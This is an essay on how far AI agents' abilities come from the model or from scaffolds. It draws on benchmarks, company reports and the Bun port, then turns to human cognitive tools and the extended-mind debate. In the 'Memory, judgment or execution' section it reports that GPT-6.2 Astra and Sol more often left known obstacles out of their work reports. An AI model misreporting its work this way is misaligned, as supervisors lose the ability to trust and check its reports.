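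Even a precise time horizon would apply only to work similar to the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) found comparable horizons in math, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because of poor perception. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark says almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Witkin's claim is still too strong, because much programming does consist of well-specified tasks with tests.

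### Success rates inside AI companies

The most detailed figures on agents in daily use come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), which estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

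*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could correct an agent's mistake or supply a fact that only the researcher knew, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

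These results are well below METR's. If agents at OpenAI complete just under half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50 percent horizon on that work is around three hours, less than a tenth of a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons at 80 percent success. He puts the horizon at about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

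Much of that gap may come from how METR times people. Its testers are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If so, messier work has to account for only the remaining three- or fourfold difference. The comparison still shows how wrong a reader can be in taking "a work week" to mean a week of an experienced employee's work.

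Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, but this is harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that part of its agents' improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Such changes could also hide some of the improvement, if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder tasks of the same length.

Outside checks are rare and limited. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed most of the increase to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times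 faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the company by the same amount.

### Large jobs with a clear target

In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. At roughly 10 tokens per line, the code alone would fill a million-token context window about five times. No model could have read it all at once, so the system had to divide the job and keep track of the parts.

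The models wrote the code for the Bun port, but most of the design came from the existing program. Agents porting software can also check their work by comparing the new version's behavior with the old one's. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can complete very large jobs despite limited context, but weak evidence that they could have designed Bun.

Research is a more direct test of design. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The agents could evidently carry out experiments without producing research that specialists would accept, though two cases are very few and authors may prefer their own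 approach.

METR found a similar weakness on a research problem with an objective score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve an already fast version. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

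METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 of their time on each 1 percent gain, so $10,000 of their time would produce a gain of about 4 percent. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each improvement. The project's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. Automatic scoring evidently doesn't remove the need for good ideas, although people also spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

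### A shop and a long game

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment it called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The scaffold let it search the web and keep notes, and people from the company Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Nearly all of its customers were Anthropic staff. When an employee questioned the staff discount, the model announced a plan to end discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

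Better notes might have reminded the model of its decision, but it would still have had to refuse customers who asked politely. Later that year, Anthropic tried newer models and added better stock records, a customer database and a procedure for checking prices. The shop mostly stopped losing money, though employees could still persuade the model to consider bad deals. Anthropic changed the model and the scaffold together, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone.

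Pokémon results are also hard to compare across models because the scaffolds differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red with a scaffold that supplied screenshots, notes and a way to press buttons. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but an independent developer had given it information from the game's memory, a map of the places it had visited, and helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Its first full run took more than 800 hours, and the developer changed the scaffold during the run. A second run with a fixed scaffold took about half as long.

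Both models struggled with things a child does easily, such as recognizing where they were and not returning to a dead end. Gemini's scaffold compensated with maps and route-finding. These runs are old and are weak evidence of how today's models would do with Claude's simpler scaffold.

### Office work

Tests built from professional work cover more occupations, but they don't involve customers or run for months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes several that OpenAI used in November 2026. In one, AA-AnalystAgent, a model works with real spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

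Requiring a correct answer on all five attempts is stricter than measuring accuracy on one, and Astra's score of 62.5 percent could arise in two very different ways. If every question were equally hard, Astra would be right about 91 percent of the time (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), and a majority vote could fix most of its occasional errors. If Astra instead always got the same questions right and missed the others, its accuracy on a single attempt would be 62.5 percent, and voting wouldn't help. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

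A legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, but a law firm can't tell from a ratio how often it would have to redo the work. The assignment also comes with a detailed brief, while lawyers in an office often have to work out what the client needs.

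### Memory, judgment or execution

The new tasks in METR's November update include work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some OpenAI researchers see a similar weakness. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that they think agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. Pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested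 a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Poor judgment explains these failures better than missing memory or careless execution, since the agents could run experiments and the tasks didn't depend on months of earlier work. But some of what looks like poor judgment may be missing context, as Patel's argument about learning on the job would suggest. METR's staff know from years of experience which evaluations are useful, and little of that experience is written down where a model could read it.

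A model's limited memory seems to matter less when the work leaves good records. A software project's code and tests record its history, which is one reason agents can do so much in software. The shop had no record of which customers had talked the model into a bad price until Anthropic added better tools.

Agents also still execute tasks unreliably, which does more harm when they don't report it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. More memory wouldn't fix that, because the model already has that information. A supervisor who can't rely on an agent's report has to inspect the work, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* adds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great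 difficulty working out what the user wanted, which fits the mostly negative user feedback he collected.

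## The human record with writing, notation and tools

People at work also forget things and lose their place, and they use files, forms and instruments to compensate. Supporters of unhobbling find this encouraging. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine people who weren't allowed to use calculators or computers. Others compare human DNA, which they say has changed little in 10,000 years, to a fixed amount of pretraining. People with language, writing and tools have still far outdone their ancestors, so they think modest additions to a fixed model might also greatly increase what it can do.

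This argument may be wrong to count language as an addition. In *Précis of Origins of the modern mind*, the psychologist Merlin Donald describes three transitions over the past two million years. Humans gained mimetic skill (roughly, acting things out and rehearsing them), then language, and then external symbols such as writing. Mimetic skill and language depend on biological memory, while external symbols depend on technology. Donald thinks the brain and culture evolved together, so the capacity for language is more like part of the base model. Only external symbols clearly fit the analogy. He argues that they changed the memory system people think with, including what biological memory has to do.

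More people also means more inventions and more specialists. The world had several million people 10,000 years ago and has over eight billion today, so we can't tell from history alone how much the tools contributed. Experiments can measure the effect of particular tools.

### Counting without number words

People invent particular words, though the capacity for language may be biological, and some languages have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) studied the Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon. When the researchers added spools of thread one at a time, every speaker used the word *hói* for a single spool. When the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used the same word for as many as six. *Hói* seems to mean roughly "few", and the Pirahã apparently have no word even for "one".

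The researchers then set out spools and asked adults to put down the same number of balloons.

| How the spools were arranged | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã did well when they could put a balloon next to each spool, which doesn't require knowing the total. They estimated when they had to remember the quantity or carry it from one line to another. With the spools hidden, their answers had a standard deviation of about 15 percent of the quantity, or about 1.5 balloons for ten spools. Frank and colleagues call number words a cognitive technology for keeping track of exact quantities, and conclude that people can have the idea of an exact quantity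 without them.

The Pirahã differ from English speakers in many other ways, so a second experiment tested only English speakers. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2011) gave them similar tasks while another verbal task kept them from counting in words. The participants fell back on the same kind of estimation as the Pirahã. This is close to an ablation, since the same people did worse without the tool.

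Pitt and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that language makes large exact number concepts possible. They tested the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose adults differ in how high they can count. People matched quantities exactly only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. The two research teams disagree about whether the concepts depend on language, but both found that learning a short list of words greatly improves what people can do with quantities.

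### Multiplying 73 by 27

In Arabic numerals, 73 × 27 takes four single-digit products: 3 × 7, 7 × 7, 3 × 2 and 7 × 2. Putting each in its proper column gives 21 + 490 + 60 + 1,400 = 1,971.

In Roman numerals, the problem is LXXIII × XXVII. One way to solve it is to multiply LXXIII by each symbol of XXVII in turn:

| Symbol | Product with LXXIII |
|---|---|
| X | DCCXXX |
| X | DCCXXX |
| V | CCLLLVVV |
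| I | LXXIII |
| I | LXXIII |

Together, the products contain two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is. Trading five Is for a V, two Vs for an X, and so on gives MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971. The method works, but it requires 30 products of single symbols and many trades.

The example shows that Roman numerals can support some written arithmetic, although World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* says that they don't and that nobody did arithmetic with them. People had a better tool, a counting board on which they moved counters between lines for ones, tens and so on. They calculated on the board and recorded the result in Roman numerals, which was easy to do.

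Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain why notation matters by dividing the multiplication of two terms into five steps. For 70 × 20, they are:

1. Find the power of ten in each number, which is 1 for both.
2. Add the powers to get 2.
3. Find the value of each digit, 7 and 2.
4. Multiply the digits to get 14.
5. Attach the power to the product, which gives 14 × 10², or 1,400.

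In Arabic numerals, a digit's position shows its power of ten, so the information for steps 1, 2 and 5 is on the page. The person still has to know what the digits mean and remember that 7 × 2 is 14. In the ancient Greek system, a single letter stood for a whole value such as 300, so the reader had to separate the 3 from the hundreds mentally. All five steps relied on information in the head. Zhang and Norman conclude in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995) that hard numerical tasks combine information on the page with information in the mind. A good notation reduces the mental work, but it doesn't help someone who never learned the multiplication table.

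### A person with paper, and a crew with charts

In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing based his machine on a person calculating on paper divided into squares. The person can see only a few symbols at once and has a finite number of "states of mind". Each step is simple, such as changing one symbol or looking at a nearby square. With enough paper, the person can use these steps to carry out any calculation that follows a fixed procedure.

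Turing also imagined a person who stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note replaces the person's state of mind, so they can resume from the paper alone. Meyerson and colleagues used much the same arrangement for their million moves of Tower of Hanoi. But as with Schuurmans's machine, someone still has to come up with the procedure.

In real work, someone else has often done that in advance. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied the crew who navigated a U.S. Navy ship. Near land, they took compass bearings on landmarks, drew the bearings as lines on a chart, and found the ship's position where the lines crossed. Hutchins treats the whole team and its instruments as one computing system. He argues that a person using a tool has radically different cognitive properties from the same person alone.

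Navigators, for example, use the three-minute rule to find a ship's speed in knots. They take the distance in yards that the ship travels in three minutes and drop two zeros, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards. Whoever chose the three-minute interval did the algebra once, so navigators don't have to. A scaffold builder who divides a problem into stages saves a model work in a similar way.

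Adding people or messages doesn't always help. Hutchins found that groups have their own difficulties, and in his computer simulations, more communication sometimes made a group's thinking worse.

### Who made the tools?

Humans invented writing, charts and numerals without help from any other species. A skeptic can therefore say that inventing these tools is evidence of human intelligence, and that a model using tools made by engineers has not shown the same ability. This is a good objection to crediting a model with everything its scaffold achieves.

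But individual people inherit nearly all their tools too. No sailor on Hutchins's ship invented the chart, and place-value notation developed over many centuries. It would be fairer to ask whether a model can use inherited tools well and sometimes improve them, as Astra did when it wrote new programs for each ARC-AGI-3 game, than to ask it to match the inventions of a whole civilization. The navigation team also had to reorganize its work during one incident, when the available information changed.

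A more serious problem for the analogy is that the same tool doesn't help every user. Frank and colleagues point out that human adults do things with exact numbers that other animals can't do even after extensive training. Number symbols can transform what a child can do but help a chimpanzee much less. The human record therefore shows that external aids can greatly help a mind that is ready for them. It can't show that they will be enough for a particular machine, because the dispute is over whether the machine has what it needs to benefit from them.

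### Tools that change their users

Unlike a model in a scaffold, people who use a tool for years change as they use it, and some eventually manage without it.

Expert abacus users can calculate on an imagined abacus. In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned this technique. The children seemed to picture the abacus as a few separate columns. A verbal task disrupted their arithmetic relatively little, which suggests they had learned a way to handle exact numbers that depends less on words.

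Barner and colleagues then ran a three-year randomized trial with 204 schoolchildren, reported in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016). The children who learned mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the control group, but their basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory, didn't improve. Those who began with better spatial working memory learned the technique better.

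Learning to read also changes the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), scanned 63 adults, including 10 who couldn't read and 22 who had learned as adults. In readers, an area of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to writing, and another area responded more strongly to speech. People who had learned to read as adults showed most of these differences too. The study compared different people instead of following the same ones over time, so other effects of schooling may explain some of the differences. But the stronger response to speech suggests that learning to read also affects how people process spoken language.

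Mental abacus and literacy resemble post-training more than scaffolding, because they change the learner in ways that remain when the abacus or the text is taken away. So do number words, which people have to learn and remember. The calculator and the chart are closer to scaffolding, but their users also needed training. The human record is better evidence for combining training with tools than for adding tools to a system that never changes.

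Training already gives models some of this education, because the training text includes a lot of arithmetic, maps and code. A model in use is therefore more like an educated adult who has stopped forming new memories than a prehistoric person who has just been given writing tools.

### Living by notes

A few people have been in nearly that position. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known in research papers as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, he could hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, but he forgot new events within minutes. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he once remembered the number 584 for about 15 minutes by repeatedly working through a scheme that connected its digits, but soon forgot both the number and the scheme. His working memory was somewhat like a very small context window.

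But H.M. could still learn some things. Milner had him trace a star while he saw his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days although he didn't remember practicing. He later learned a few facts about people who became famous after his operation. A model with frozen weights can't learn even this much from use, but it can reread a million tokens of notes far faster than any patient could.

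Notes help some patients much more than others. Clive Wearing, a British musician, developed severe amnesia after a brain infection in 1985. He filled his diary with entries saying that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out earlier ones that said the same. He recognized his handwriting but didn't believe what he had written, and the diary didn't restore his sense of a continuous past. Yet he could still play the piano and conduct, which he had learned before his illness.

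A patient known as J.C., who was a law student when a brain hemorrhage left him severely amnesic, did much better. According to a 1997 account by the neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson with J.C. and Evelyn Hughes, he spent years building a system of diaries, notes, recordings and alarms that let him live alone and run a small chair-caning business. His case is the best human evidence that notes can make up for a missing memory. But he had to develop the habit of using them, and he learned to cane chairs through practice, not by looking up instructions.

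The case of another patient, H.D., is the most relevant to Patel's question about learning on the job. In the late 1980s, the psychologists Elizabeth Glisky and Daniel Schacter trained her for a data-entry job by dividing it into small parts and having her practice each one many times. She then did the job successfully in an office. Her training was more like the practice environments that AI companies build than a notes file. It worked because a teacher already knew what the job required and the job stayed much the same. Those conditions often don't hold for the work that people want to give to AI agents.

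## Whether the intelligence belongs to the model or the whole system

J.C. could keep an appointment as long as he had his diary. This describes what he and the diary could do together, but explaining how he did it also means accounting for, for example, the years he spent learning to use notes and the abilities his illness had spared. Two people could agree on all the facts about J.C. and still disagree about whether the diary was part of his memory or only a substitute for it.

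Arguments about scaffolds often mix up these questions. One person says a model can solve ARC's games, meaning that a system containing the model wins them. Another denies it, meaning that the engineers' code explains the wins, or that winning this way doesn't count as intelligence. They may agree about everything that happened. Philosophers argued over similar cases long before language models had scaffolds.

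### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga walks to 53rd Street because she believes the museum is there, and she had that belief even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook entry explains Otto's walk in the same way, so he also had the belief before he opened the notebook. They conclude that part of his mind is outside his head.

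Their general principle is that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens elsewhere. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of their thinking.

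Not every tool qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past and wrote it down for that reason.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers give four conditions for counting a notebook as part of its owner's mind: the owner consults it routinely, can access its contents easily, trusts them automatically, and consciously endorsed them in the past. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary, and expect the internet to fail several of them for most people. A notes file that a scaffold puts in the context window at every step could meet the first three. A folder that a model searches only when a user asks would fail the first. But meeting these conditions doesn't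 make a memory system well engineered. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, memory became harmful because agents trusted it automatically and kept following outdated entries.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole argument in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They joke that Clark would explain why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 by saying it was coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, in which someone infers that a thing is part of a thinker because the thinker interacts with it closely. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, for example, but they aren't part of the muscle.

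Adams and Aizawa hold that whether a process is cognitive depends on its nature. They propose that thinking must involve content that, unlike written words, doesn't get its meaning from social convention. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. He claims only that the right kind of coupling makes the notebook part of a system that thinks. This answers the joke about the pencil, but Adams and Aizawa are right that dependence doesn't show what each part contributes. Their criterion is less useful for judging scaffolds, because applying it requires first deciding whether a language model's internal states have the right kind of meaning. If they don't, the model and its scaffold both fail.

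### The man who memorizes the rules

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He doesn't know any Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to match symbols by shape and pass back other symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

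According to the systems reply, the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that supporters think the example directs attention to the wrong agent. A response to Searle in The New York Review of Books describes a distinction between levels as central to the reply.

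Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, without the room, so "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him". The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. This inference is unreliable, because part of a person can use information that the person doesn't have. For example, the visual system estimates distance from small differences between the images in the two eyes, although most people couldn't say what those differences are.

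Searle's better objection is that the systems reply assumes what it should prove. Its only evidence that the system understands is that the system gives the right answers, and the dispute is over whether right answers are enough. But Searle grants that the answers are right, so his argument can't show that a model in a scaffold will fail at a job. It concerns only whether we should call the model's success understanding.

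The man who memorizes the rules also shows that where a method is stored doesn't show who invented it. He can now answer Chinese questions anywhere, without the rulebook, but other people wrote the rules. Similarly, if developers train a model to carry out a search that a scaffold used to run, the model can run that search in any scaffold, but people still invented it.

### Skill and where it came from

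François Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence addresses this difference. AI researchers have long complained that once a computer can do something, critics say it doesn't require thinking. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defends the critics. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, which is good evidence that the person can learn other things. A chess program may play well only because its programmers were intelligent, and crediting the program with intelligence confuses their thinking with what it produced.

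A scaffold supplies prior knowledge, so it is one way for developers to "buy" skill for a system, in Chollet's word. But Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure when the only goal is to do that task as specified. Measuring skill is no longer enough when the system will have to handle situations its designers never considered.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning new skills efficiently, but says it is hard to deny that such learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right. Chollet's definition identifies something worth measuring, but it doesn't settle how everyone should use the word "intelligence".

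Engineers tend to judge the whole system by its results. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines a compound system as one that handles tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool or other programs. In its hypothetical example, a model solves 30 percent of programming contest problems. Tripling the training budget might raise that to 35 percent, while a system that samples many programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80 percent. Google's AlphaCode 2 takes a similar approach, generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem and then filtering them.

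For someone who needs working programs, 80 percent is better than 35, whichever part of the system produced the improvement. But engineers also have to find out which part it was. For example, Zaharia and colleagues ask whether a developer with a limited budget should spend more of it on the search tool or on the model.

*AI as systems not just models* adds that a language model by itself is an inert file that can't produce text until someone supplies a prompt and a method for choosing tokens. Every published score, including those from ARC Prize's Standard harness, is therefore the score of some system. Since nobody can test a model alone, it makes more sense to measure how much each part contributes.

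### Three tests of credit

Three tests can help to divide the credit:

- Authorship: did the builder or the model work out the difficult part of the solution?
- Transfer: does the same addition help with kinds of tasks that its builder hadn't seen?
- Removal: how well does the system do without the addition?

The table applies them to four additions from the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Addition | Who supplied the solution | Does it help on unseen tasks? | What remains without it |
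|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of a person's moves in one game | The person who played | No | Whatever the model can do unaided |
| A general log and a code interpreter | Mostly the model | Yes, including in NetHack | Part of the score |
| Tools that the model writes for itself | The model, perhaps using familiar designs | Each tool suits one game, but the model can write more | The ability to write the tools again |
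| Keeping the model's earlier reasoning, with compaction | The model | Yes, in games that weren't public | About half the score for Astra at high effort |

A scaffold that replays recorded moves, like the replay program from *ARC-AGI-3*, is the extreme case of one written for a single game, since no model has to choose any of the moves. This suggests running the removal test in reverse, by taking away the model or swapping in a much weaker one and seeing whether the score drops. Most scaffolds written for one game would leave the model something to do. If the builder explains the goal and the keys but the model finds the route, the model deserves credit for the route.

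In PRO-LONG, both the model and its tools contribute to the score. The log supplies memory and the code interpreter runs programs, but the model has to decide what to look for, write those programs and work out the rules of the game.

In PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra wrote a suitable tool for each game, such as a maze solver. That solver is unlikely to work in a painting game, but only the ability to write suitable tools has to transfer. If someone deleted the maze solver, Astra could presumably write another, but it couldn't run one without the interpreter. Giving the finished tools to a weaker model would be informative. If that model won, the tools would contain most of the solution, though Astra would still deserve the credit for writing them.

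People built PRO-LONG, so these tools don't make up a whole scaffold. A stronger test of whether a model can build its own scaffold would be to give it an unfamiliar job and only a command line, and have it design its own memory, checks and division of work.

Removing a component is most misleading as a test of what a model lacks when that component keeps the model's own earlier reasoning. At high effort, Astra scored 45 points lower in the Standard harness than with the adapter, a bigger drop than GPT-5.5 had without PRO-LONG's log. Judged by removal alone, the adapter would seem to make up for a bigger weakness in the model than the log does, but the reasoning it keeps is Astra's own. According to ARC Prize, on the runs that solved a game in both harnesses, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter, which fits the explanation that it no longer had to rework the same things.

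Clark and Chalmers point out that removing an external part lowers a system's competence just as removing part of a brain would, so a large drop shows only that the system needed the part. By contrast, the man who memorized Searle's rules does just as well without the rulebook, although he wrote none of it. Telling these cases apart requires all three tests.

### Where the answer matters

The distinction between model and system matters when comparing models. When Google introduced Gemini, it reported a score of 90.04 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 86.4 for GPT-4. But Google's system had sampled 32 chains of thought from Gemini for each question and used the most common answer if enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 had answered after seeing five worked examples. With five examples, Gemini scored 83.7, below GPT-4. Someone choosing a product might reasonably compare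 the best systems, but showing that one network is better than another requires testing both under similar conditions. Even then, a shared scaffold may suit one model better, as CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.6.

The source of a gain also affects forecasts. If experts had to study a task to build its scaffold, repeating the gain on other tasks will take more experts and more time, whereas a gain from a general setting can spread to other work as soon as developers turn the setting on. A forecaster who ignored every gain from scaffolds would miss ideas that later move into models, as chain of thought did. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) call this route "AI system-to-model innovation", which is also the title of their paper. Their institute, Georgetown University's CSET, credits it with progress in several prominent areas of AI over the last decade.

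Claims that a component is missing should also specify whether it is missing from the network or the whole system. "The network can't store new experiences in its weights" is a different claim from "the system can't use past experience", and adding a notes file could refute only the second. LeCun can therefore be right that a pure language model doesn't search for a plan, even if a system built around one does. To establish that AGI needs a new kind of network, a skeptic also has to show that the system can't do what the missing component would have done. Patel's argument that notes can't hold some skills is an attempt to show this, as is the prediction in the "contortions" objection that long context will fail on jobs lasting weeks.

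Sometimes the disagreement is only about words. Suppose two people agree on Astra's scores in both harnesses, on what the adapter does, and on how Astra would perform in new games and other scaffolds. One says Astra is intelligent, and the other says only Astra with its adapter is. They would make the same predictions and choose the same system for a job, so no further experiment could settle their disagreement.

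Clark and Chalmers say their thesis is more than a choice of words because it encourages scientists to study notebooks and instruments with methods they once used only for processes in the head. That is a good reason to study whole systems, as Hutchins did on a ship, but scientists can do so without deciding where the mind ends.

The choice of words can also have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act gives providers of AI models different duties from providers of AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and over 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, finds that neither term has a clear, consistent definition. A company that builds a scaffold around another company's model may therefore find it hard to tell which duties apply to it.
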